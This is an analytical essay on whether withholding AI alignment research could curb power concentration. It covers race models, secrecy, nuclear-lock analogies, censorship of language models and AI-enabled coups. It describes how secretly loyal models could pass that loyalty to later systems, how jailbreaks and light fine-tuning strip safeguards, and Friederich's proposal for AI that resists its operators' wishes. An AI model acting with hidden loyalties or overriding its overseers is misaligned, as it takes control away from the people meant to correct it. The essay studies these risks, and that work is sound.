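Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled how AI companies trade safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, though not all, AI systems and tell every company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. This happens because the breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, so companies can build more powerful systems at the same risk as before, and fear of being beaten pushes them to do it.

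Research that makes a powerful system safer can still raise the chance of disaster if a company then releases that system instead of a weaker, safer one. Suppose a company can release a powerful system with a 20% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it chooses the weaker one. If research then cuts the danger of the powerful system to 12%, the company may decide that the extra performance is now worth the risk and switch, which raises its chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 12%. If the research had cut the danger to 3%, the company would have switched and become safer.

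A reckless company would have released the powerful system even without the safety improvement. Even the modest improvement therefore lowers its risk, from 20% to 12%, because the company has nothing more powerful to switch to. Modeling Cooperation describes such companies as at the "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Better safety knowledge always lowers risk at that boundary, but away from it only the largest improvements are sure to do so.

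*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a related case in which two states race to use a powerful technology. Each gains knowledge over time and may catch up with the other. In every period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can use it without danger. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race, where e is less than 1, and 0 if it wins.

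The paper then varies the chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version. In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3.

- If the chance is below about 17%, both states always use their most powerful version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold off unless it catches up.
- Above about 20%, the leader can hold off too, and if the states draw level they use a weaker version.

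Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore move the states from the last situation to the first and raise the total risk over the whole race. The paper proves a general version of this for states that are level with each other. While the danger of the most powerful version is above a threshold, the states use something safer, so reducing that danger doesn't change total risk. Total risk jumps when the danger falls to the threshold, and every further reduction in danger then lowers total risk. The proof assumes that the weaker version is quite safe and works moderately well, and that the states settle on the least risky stable behaviour, which real rivals may not do.

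Total risk falls if developers are already using the most dangerous system they can build, or if the safety improvement outweighs the extra risks they take in response. Otherwise, they may trade some or all of the safety gain for performance, and may occasionally add enough risk to leave the total higher than before.

How often "more than all" happens is uncertain. Modeling Cooperation calls it an edge case that depends on restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice, but Stafford and colleagues find it in a wide range of calculations. Their set-up may explain part of the difference. States in it choose between a few distinct versions of the technology, so a small change in safety can cause a large change in behaviour.

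This is the best formal reason to doubt that alignment research always helps, and an obstructor can use it to support their case. If developers use the whole safety gain to increase performance, then removing that gain should make them return to weaker systems, with no increase in accident risk. Someone who worries about power would welcome this result, because everyone's AI would be less powerful, including that of the group they fear.

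But only careful developers would accept a weaker system in exchange for lower risk. In the invented example, if obstruction prevents the research that cut the danger to 12%, the careful company goes back to its weaker system and a 5% risk. The reckless company keeps the powerful system, so it now has the better product, but its risk goes back up to 20%.

The case for obstructing safety research is weaker when the rivals are bitter enemies, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they want to keep AI from a hostile power. When states are more hostile to each other, they use the most powerful version of their AI even if it is quite dangerous, so a safety improvement reduces their caution less. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies than between mild rivals.

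The paper supports a much narrower kind of withholding. Researchers might sometimes do better to hold back small safety improvements until they have a large one, or to make less powerful versions safer so that states use those instead of more powerful ones. Stafford and colleagues say that safety research on weapons isn't always harmful.

They also find that caution depends on a competitor's position. When enmity is high and the technology works fairly well even in its early form, a state that is somewhat behind gambles on it because it can't win any other way. If it catches up, it can be more careful, and the total risk falls. A state that is hopelessly behind doesn't take the gamble.

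In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simple race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. National AI programmes may not behave like players in a game, but the result suggests that a careful developer could become less careful if obstruction put it behind. That makes it harder to assume that the same competitors will always be the least cautious.

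### Does a shared danger help rivals cooperate?

If everyone knew that superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, nobody would have much reason to race for it. Someone who obstructs alignment research might hope that leaving alignment unsolved would make rivals agree to stop.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the best argument for part of this hope. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence is that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, a race is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished. The system would have to improve very fast to give such an advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control it. And whoever did control it could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one.

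They think the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because winning is so dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with payoffs like these for either state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
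|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the state's confidence that its rival is holding back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state should hold back if p is above 1/9, about 11%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman also expect that states could detect a superintelligence project fairly easily, since it would need enormous data centres.

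The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a similar conclusion about companies in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, a firm weighs the growth in profits from developing its technology a bit further against the added risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of disaster, the firm would continue whatever its rival did. At a 4% risk, it would rather stop if its rival stopped too, so the firms face a coordination problem.

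Coordination can still fail. If the firms have little trust in each other to be rational, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and both outcomes are stable. More danger doesn't fix this, because each firm still has to believe the other will respond to it.

The Manhattan Project is a warning that competitors may go ahead despite fears of catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues recount that physicists feared in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists later found mistakes in the calculations behind this fear, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The project went ahead anyway, and people were building the bomb partly because they feared Nazi Germany would build one first.

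### Would solving alignment leave rivals with more to fight over?

In one respect, solving alignment would make racing more attractive. In the table, a state that races alone gets only 2, largely because it might lose control of what it builds. If researchers solved alignment, that payoff, w, would be higher. The state should hold back only if p is above 1/(11 − w), a threshold that rises from 1/9 when w is 2 to 1/3 when w is 8. If w is above 10, the state races no matter how much it trusts its rival, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

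Katzke and Futerman's own example supports this. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival would go ahead. If alignment research cut the risk of losing control to 1%, the state would go ahead more eagerly, and if obstruction raised that risk to 25%, the state would wait.

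This point does favour the obstructor, but it matters only if the government knows that the risk is 25% and not 10%, and its rival draws the same conclusion. Good alignment tests are one of the main ways of finding out how large the risk is. Loss of control is also only one of the three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the risk of a preventive war, and might increase it, since a rival would be more certain that the finished system would work. Nor would it protect a democracy from the people in charge of the project. Winning might therefore still be worth well under 10. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

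Newer models give a reason to think that progress on safety makes restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research. The threshold rises at a constant fraction of the firms' top speed, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the leader's capability is above it. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

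In this model, faster safety progress makes pacing more likely, because firms that keep to the threshold can still grow. Suppose profits rise by 5% a year when both firms race, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant once they are above the threshold. Two evenly matched firms then do better by pacing than by racing only if that risk is at least (1 − g) × 5%, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The minimum risk is 4% if g is one fifth and 1% if g is four fifths.

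Obstruction would lower g, the speed of safety progress, which makes racing more likely. But it might also make each step beyond the threshold more dangerous, which makes pacing more likely. Fudenberg and Koh treat these as separate quantities, and nobody has measured either. Faster safety progress may not prevent a race, which can be stable even when the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing, so it becomes harder the longer a company can hide its best models.

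Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies with illustrative numbers. The companies go from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. They hurry mostly because of the commercial prize for arriving first. If one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly follow, which achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In this model, the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

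These numbers depend heavily on assumptions, several of which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and nobody can check the catastrophe probability used as an input. They also show that safety research can't replace slowing down. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

But the benefit of slowing down depends on safety research. In Gan's model, a year of research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A year at half that rate cuts it to about 60%. With no progress on safety, a slower race would mostly mean more months with equally dangerous systems, and the companies would have much less reason to agree to it.

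## Can alignment knowledge be kept from one group only?

When everybody knows less about alignment, careful developers suffer along with reckless ones. Obstructors could try to avoid this by letting the research go ahead and withholding the results only from the group they fear.

We can see what targeted obstruction would achieve by giving the two groups in the probability model separate chances of aligning the decisive system if they build it. The feared group still has a 60% chance of building that system. Obstruction lowers its chance of aligning it from 70% to 50%, while the others' chance stays at 70%.

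| Who controls AI | No obstruction | Targeted obstruction | General obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feared group | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Others | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Nobody (misaligned AI) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Targeted obstruction lowers the feared group's chance of control by 12 points, as much as general obstruction does, but spares the others the 8-point loss that general obstruction causes. The others' chance stays at 0.28 because they build the system no more often than before, so misaligned AI's chance of control rises by the full 12 points. The others' share of the futures in which some human group is in control grows from 40% to 48%, but only because there are fewer of those futures. Their chance of control would rise only if the feared group noticed that it lacked good methods and waited while somebody else finished first.

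This is still much better for the obstructor than general obstruction, which was worthwhile only if they valued rule by the feared group at less than −2/3. With targeted obstruction, every lost point moves from rule by the feared group to misaligned AI, so obstruction is worthwhile if the obstructor thinks that group's rule would be worse than misaligned AI by any margin, whatever q is. For somebody who values that group's rule at −0.5, general obstruction lowers the expected value of the future from 0.07 to 0.05, while targeted obstruction raises it to 0.13. The obstructor still has to prefer a misaligned AI, which might kill everyone, to being ruled by that group.

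Few people can try to keep alignment knowledge from one group only, because only someone who has the knowledge can share it with some developers and not others. A researcher who refuses to work on alignment can't choose who goes without the result, and neither can a campaigner who persuades a government to cut grants. A company, government or circle of researchers that wanted to choose would have to do the research first and then guard it well.

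### "The Alignment Trap" and the opposite proposal

"The Alignment Trap" argues that obedient AI could remove the limits dictators have always faced because they depend on other people. The East German secret police relied on informants who made mistakes or changed sides, and Soviet officials couldn't process information fast enough to run an economy. The essay also argues that safer AI attracts more investment and so arrives sooner. It therefore proposes that researchers consider keeping safety advances private, as many already do with capability results.

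The proposal is to restrict publication in general, but secrecy favours whoever already has the result. The essay is addressed especially to people at the leading AI companies, and it warns about the power those companies might gain. If a researcher at one of them stops publishing, the employer still has the result, while competitors, regulators and universities don't. Suppose the employer is the feared group. Secrecy then obstructs the other groups instead. The employer's chance of alignment stays at 0.7 and the others' falls to 0.5, so the employer's chance of controlling aligned AI stays at 0.42, the others' drops to 0.20, and the chance of misaligned AI rises to 0.38.

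Commenters on the essay mostly had a different objection, which was that withholding alignment techniques might not slow AI development much. One agreed that almost any technique for giving AI good values would work even better for making it follow orders, and expected a permanent dictatorship to follow. This commenter still had doubts about hiding the techniques, because the alternative to controllable AI was probably uncontrollable AI rather than slower progress. Another thought that at least one company would develop capabilities about as fast as it could anyway, in which case better methods of control are almost purely a gain in safety. A third pointed out that most of the dangers the essay attributes to people with AI also apply to an AI that seizes power for itself, since it could coordinate with its own copies. This commenter doubted that unsolved alignment would do much to stop people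 from building more powerful systems, and thought that decisions about publishing probably had to be made case by case.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong post, proposes nearly the reverse, that states keep their capability research private and publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive outputs. Publishing the method would make its rivals' systems safer while preserving its lead in capabilities, whereas classifying it would leave the risk that a rival loses control of its AI unchanged.

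Alignment research made InstructGPT a better product. This makes it hard to accept the post's claim that alignment methods can be published without strategic disadvantage because they don't help anyone win wars or build better products. The post itself concedes that RLHF improves both alignment and capabilities. For such mixed methods, it suggests removing the details that would help with capabilities, and accepting a small loss where that can't be done.

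For someone who fears a particular group, the larger drawback of sharing alignment knowledge with it is that its chance of control rises, from 0.30 to 0.42 in the example, even if its system gets no more capable. Sharing also lowers the chance of misaligned AI by 12 percentage points, so the choice depends on which outcome the reader thinks is worse.

The plan is also hard to enforce evenly. According to the post, state agencies won't publish voluntarily, so democratic institutions should compel them. But a legislature can compel only its own country's agencies, so an authoritarian rival could read what they publish without publishing its own research. The post's remedy is mutual inspection, like the inspections nuclear powers accept.

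### How alignment knowledge spreads

However an obstructor chooses the target, the secret is useful only until the target learns it. There are several ways that could happen.

Alignment knowledge spreads most obviously through published papers, as it did with RLHF. A government could forbid publication of later methods, but research communities don't divide neatly along national lines. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so a ban on sharing with China would leave a lot of work unaffected.

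Knowledge also moves with people. Someone who changes jobs still remembers how a training method works, though they can't take a data centre with them. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer. Knowledge also went the other way when a team at the same laboratory introduced residual networks in 2015, a way of building much deeper neural networks that developers everywhere adopted. Companies in the same country are even less able to keep their methods from each other, as the overlap in staff between OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

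Open-weight models spread the results of alignment work. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone run the model and train it further. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to American security, at least seven Chinese developers produce highly capable systems and release their weights. These models already follow instructions, so people who download them don't need to know how the developers achieved that. To keep aligned AI from a small state or a political faction, an obstructor would have to stop all of these developers. The most advanced systems are easier to protect because their makers can keep the weights to themselves.

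The new owner can also change whom the model serves. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, notes that developers can use RLHF to train a system to support either freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

Finally, the feared group can work out the method for itself. RAND's commentary accepts that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers discover. It argues that even a lead of months could matter, especially if AI starts to improve much faster.

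How soon somebody rediscovers a method depends on how many people are looking for it. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a 2023 forum post, gives a rough estimate of that number for robustness, the ability of a model to cope with unusual inputs. Perhaps 300,000 people work in AI, but one large machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness, and most of those dealt with present-day applications. The author guessed that a researcher whose robustness work was relevant to superintelligence had the equivalent of about ten competitors.

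On that guess, one unpublished result might stay undiscovered for a while. This helps the obstructor most in the least commercial research, where few companies are looking. But the same author thinks "hoarded secrets drop in value rapidly" and sees only niche uses for doing research without publishing it. The author also says that if a result would be bad for others to know, it is mostly better not to do the research.

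A developer with access to a safety method may not use it well. American government researchers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model from 2025, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard tricks for bypassing its safeguards worked 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. The basic methods of safety training were public by then. DeepSeek may have lacked newer methods, or it may have put less effort into safeguards, in which case secrecy would have made little difference.

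Leaks weaken targeted obstruction. Suppose the feared group has a probability r of learning the withheld methods in time to use them, which would restore its chance of alignment to 0.7. Targeted obstruction then lowers its chance of control by 12 × (1 − r) points. If r is 0.75, the reduction is 3 points instead of 12.

Secrecy also hinders people it isn't aimed at, whether or not the secret leaks. Fewer people can check a result or build on it, and allies may never hear of it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who expects that government restrictions on publishing would make a significant number of researchers look for work elsewhere. A reader of the 2023 forum post said that some people had foreseen simple AI agents built on language models, but others concerned about alignment were taken by surprise. The reader worried that secrecy would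 leave safety researchers uninformed again while capability researchers kept talking to each other.

For a person who values the feared group's rule at −0.5, a perfect secret is worthwhile only if it lowers the others' chance of alignment by less than 15 percentage points. A drop from 0.7 to 0.55 would return the expected value to 0.07, where it started. If r were 0.75, a drop of less than 4 points would cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured r or how much secrecy would lower the others' chance of alignment, but a secret that three out of four rivals would discover in time is hardly worth much damage to one's own side.

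### What could rivals share?

An obstructor who wants to withhold only some results from a rival needs to know which ones are dangerous to share. Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of research against four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

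| Kind of research | An example | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Checking a claim about a model doesn't usually improve the model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a rival could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | The parties mostly write down what they all know | States could push for standards that favour their own companies |
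| Infrastructure | Software for running safety tests, or a shared computing cluster | Simple test software needn't reveal anything sensitive | A rival could use the same software or computing power to build stronger AI |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers, or for skill at cyberattacks | Testing a model doesn't directly make it better | Tricks for getting a model's best performance also make it more useful, and cyber tests can give away secrets |

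They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't think rivals should avoid the other two. A country can protect its secrets by limiting what it lets others check. For example, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Countries could guard against a hidden way of cheating in a verification tool by developing it in the open and paying people to find flaws.

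RAND is more cautious and thinks the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss incident reporting or risk management instead. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so the United States might have something to learn. RAND mainly worries that safety methods also advance capabilities, sometimes in unexpected ways. For example, a developer could use a test of a model's cyberattack skills to train those skills. Interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

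Both analyses examine how to make a rival's AI safer without making it stronger. Neither counts the rival's control over its own AI as a separate harm, although RAND warns that more controllable AI would make China a more formidable competitor. Someone who obstructs alignment research because they fear the rival's rule has to count that control as a harm too.

Adding it changes little for the first two rows of the table. Proving how much computing power it used doesn't help a government make its AI obey, and neither does agreeing on what counts as an incident. The obstructor could share all of that and withhold only the training methods that make a system follow its owner's wishes. Some alignment methods may even be worth giving to an enemy. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a reliable way to stop an AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, if this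 reduced the overall risk and revealed nothing sensitive.

Verification also makes an agreement to limit AI easier to enforce, which should appeal to someone who fears a rival. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control. Withholding verification research from a rival would make it harder to enforce any limit on that rival.

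That leaves training methods as the natural thing to withhold, but they are hard to keep secret once they work. A company has good reason to use them in its products, its engineers know them, and competitors can see from the products that a solution exists. A government could perhaps keep a method secret in a classified project, but then outside researchers couldn't look for faults in it.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

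The United States has faced a similar choice before. A permissive action link (PAL) stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until they enter the right code. The earliest PALs were little more than locks. Later ones encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly, and some weapons wreck themselves if someone defeats their other protections. A PAL guards against a rogue officer or a thief but doesn't help a country build a bomb. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines the transfer of such technology between states in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

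In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite Ding's article for this case, say this was possible because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. RAND adds that earlier contact between the two sides was important. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and went on building weapons, so the designs did not affect whether it had them, but they gave it a way to reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch. There has been no known unauthorised nuclear explosion, but it is impossible to say how much the American designs contributed to this.

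Cooperation with China on PALs didn't work out in the same way. RAND says circumstances tended to favour sharing, but that a lack of earlier engagement got in the way. The United States did share much else with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that the two countries began working together on science after relations thawed in the early 1970s. This soon included nuclear research, civilian reactors and ways to keep them safe and secure, fields in which China had started late and wanted to learn from the Americans.

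About ten years ago, China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has enlarged its arsenal. Going without American PALs, the locks that guard against unauthorised use, didn't reduce that arsenal, but it may have left the risk of unauthorised use higher than necessary, unless Chinese engineers developed good locks on their own.

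American officials withheld PALs, which are locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, from Pakistan. They feared that with tighter control over its weapons, Pakistan would keep them at a higher state of readiness, raising the total risk. There was also little earlier cooperation to build on. Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, kept them without the American locks. The refusal made an accident less likely only if Pakistan would otherwise have kept its weapons readier to fire, and there is no way to check that.

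So in all three countries the decision about locks could affect the risk of unauthorised use, but it had no visible effect on who had nuclear weapons. If alignment knowledge worked the same way, withholding it from a feared group would raise the risk of accidents without reducing the group's power.

The officials' reasoning about Pakistan gives some support to obstructing alignment research. RAND applies it to AI, suggesting that China would be more likely to use AI it could control in its armed forces and other critical systems. If that AI were only a little safer and still unreliable, it could set off a military crisis or a catastrophe that spread beyond China. On this view, a rival with an unreliable AI would at least keep it out of critical systems. But the rival would do so only if it knew how unreliable its AI was and acted on that knowledge.

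The comparison fails in a more basic way, which supports the case for obstruction. A PAL only stops people other than the owner from using a bomb, so a country without PALs keeps the full military value of its weapons. A misaligned AI, however, may not do what its owner wants at all. Withholding alignment knowledge could therefore deprive a feared group of the power it was after.

But it would do so by leaving the group with an AI that pursues its own goals. An unlocked bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, and then destroys only one place. By contrast, the decisive system in the model could dominate everyone, including the people who withheld the methods that might have controlled it.

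The timing also differs. The United States dealt with countries that already had nuclear weapons, so a lock couldn't help them get their first one. Nobody yet has an AI that could dominate the world, and a training method shared today could help a rival make a more useful product, earn more money and build such an AI sooner. Sharing alignment research with a feared group is therefore riskier than giving the Soviet Union a lock was. Verification tools and incident reports are closer to the PAL, because a rival can use them without its AI getting better at carrying out orders.

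## Which alignment research helps a group seize power, and which hinders it?

Alignment research includes methods that make AI obey, which could help a feared group seize power, and tests that expose an executive's hidden influence over a model, which could stop that group. Several lines of research do both, so someone who hopes to keep AI away from tyrants needs to know what each one does.

### Obedience as a source of power

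Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that an AGI's obedience is itself the danger, because it would give the operators the use of an intellect far beyond any human's. He describes three ways this could end badly. The operators could use the AGI as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal. A dictator could use it to watch the population, defeat foreign enemies and perhaps extend his own life, which would put off the problem of succession. Or a ruler could hand more and more decisions to the AGI until he couldn't take them back.

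Friederich thinks this danger would last longer than the danger from misaligned AI. Once people know how to align AGI, the risk of misalignment should fall close to zero. But obedient AGI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because good operators can turn bad or be replaced by bad ones. He thinks laws on who may use it wouldn't be enough, and he compares an AGI that obeys a political leader to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules meant to restrain him.

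Friederich proposes AI systems that respect human rights and resist takeover by any individual, much as universities use academic freedom to protect themselves from powerful people. He calls such systems "unaligned" because they wouldn't simply obey an operator, though he accepts that others might call them value-aligned. Researchers would have to work out how to build them and check that they really did resist a takeover, which is alignment research in the wider sense. His proposal is therefore not an argument for obstruction, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

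One of his remarks does support the case for obstruction. He suggests that developers who aim for obedience and fall short might accidentally produce a benign, independent AI. He offers this as a reason for hope, but it would take a lot of luck, since an AI that ignores its operators' wishes needn't respect anyone's rights.

### Whose goals, how closely and for how long

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that aligned AGI could concentrate power but deny that this follows from the definition of alignment. Whether it does depends partly on the alignment target. A system aligned with a company's board may override everyone else's interests, but a target that includes everyone whose interests matter morally leaves out nobody whose interests the system could disregard.

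The degree of alignment matters too. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power for itself, but not enough to carry out a long conspiracy for someone else. In a worse case, a partly aligned system could help its operators with a single catastrophic act and still turn on them later.

They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. Suppose a president commissions an AI to run fair elections, which is what she wants at the time. Four years later she is losing and wants to cancel the vote. A statically aligned system keeps the goals she had at the start, so it holds the election anyway. A dynamically aligned system follows her goals as they change, so it cancels the vote. Dynamic alignment allows more sophisticated misuse because the operator can revise a plan as it unfolds. But static alignment can turn into misalignment when circumstances change. If a flood made it dangerous to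 vote on the planned day, the statically aligned system might still hold the election.

Current training seems to produce both dynamic and static alignment. Teaching a model to follow any instruction looks dynamic, while teaching it a fixed set of human preferences looks static. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which matters more.

In principle, research could make accidents less likely without helping a would-be ruler. But the people who invent an alignment technique don't control how others use it. Anyone with enough access to a model can use the same technique to replace the developer's target with another, and the system may then work against even the people whose interests the developer had included.

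### What users and designers can do with each technique

The risk from a technique depends on who can use it. A designer can change a finished system that its users have to accept as it is.

RLHF and similar feedback methods usually aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make the model useful to people with bad intentions, and harmlessness training is supposed to make it refuse to help them. But users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, often by exploiting conflicts between the three aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with too little training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even without any training to refuse requests.

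Designers have an easier time because they can train the model towards any preferences they like and remove earlier safety training with a tiny amount of further training. Customers who can retrain a model through a company's interface can do some of this, and people who download its weights can do all of it.

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces human feedback with feedback from an AI that follows written principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its inventors' admission that it lowers "the barrier to training AI models that behave in ways their creators intend". It may also reduce the number of people a plotter has to involve, because a few people can rewrite a list of principles. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, which used human feedback, and some of them might have noticed if the company had asked them to reward loyalty to its chief executive.

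In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then add that pattern while the model runs to make it more honest. The same method can make the model less honest. Ordinary users of a private model can't do this because they can't reach its internals, so the technique mainly strengthens designers and anyone who steals the weights.

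Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry more about an AI's designers than about its users. They note that GPT-4 refused some requests even from its own designers, but only because the designers chose to train it that way. A government or a dictator could force designers to train it differently.

Two other lines of research are harder to classify as helping or hindering a group that wants to seize power. Corrigibility means people can correct an AI's goals after they have built it. It is one of the best protections against an accident, but it also lets whoever is in charge give the AI new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct route to catastrophic misuse from robustness research, which includes making models resist hostile prompts, because it doesn't determine the model's goals.

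They examined only a few techniques and call their conclusions speculative. Their main argument is that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard with AI that nobody had aligned at all. This is plausible, but they are comparing today's methods with having none. Obstruction can't take away the methods developers already have, so it can affect only improvements on them.

### What censors already do

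Ball and Hackemann look at misuse that has already happened. They examine three stages at which a company or government can control what a language model tells people, and draw many of their cases from press reports.

| Stage | What the controller needs | How deep the change goes | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The whole training process, with great expertise and computing power | The model never learns the missing material | Chinese companies remove "problematic" information and compile lists of banned keywords |
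| Training on preferences or guidelines | The model's weights and moderate to high computing power | It lasts, but further training can undo it | China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
| Control while the model runs | Access to the running system and little else | It is superficial, and easy to change or remove | A Chinese model, Yi-large, wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal |

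Filtering can also affect models from developers the censor doesn't control. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script.

Private owners do this too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, and the model's politics soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. One of these instructions was to be more "politically incorrect", and the "MechaHitler" episode followed. Better alignment methods might let an owner shift a model's politics without anyone noticing, so the obstructor's concern is reasonable here.

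The other cases give less support to obstructing alignment research. Keyword lists and filters that delete answers are crude tools that censors can build without new alignment research. Ball and Hackemann also acknowledge that a government can ban foreign models, as China does. Stopping alignment research would leave these censors with nearly all the tools they use now.

The cases suggest that robustness research could directly help a ruler. Making a model resist clever prompts keeps a terrorist from getting bomb instructions out of it, but also keeps a Chinese student from getting the history of the Tiananmen Square massacre out of a censored model.

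Some research would make censorship easier to expose, so obstructing it would help the censor. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests of political bias and suppressed information that outsiders can run without the developer's help. They also want several competing models, because finding out that a model is censored is of little use to people who have no alternative.

### How AI could make a coup easier

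Censorship mostly helps people who already have power, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize it. Like "The Alignment Trap", it starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people. That dependence could end once AI that outperformed top human experts replaced soldiers and officials. AI wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

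The report identifies three sources of danger. The first is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without anyone settling what they should do if an order is illegal. The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeyed him could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later systems, eventually including the army's robots. The third is exclusive access, which would let a few people use AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy far beyond their opponents' capabilities.

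Alignment research affects loyalty most directly. Exclusive access depends more on how much the best models cost to build and who is allowed to use them.

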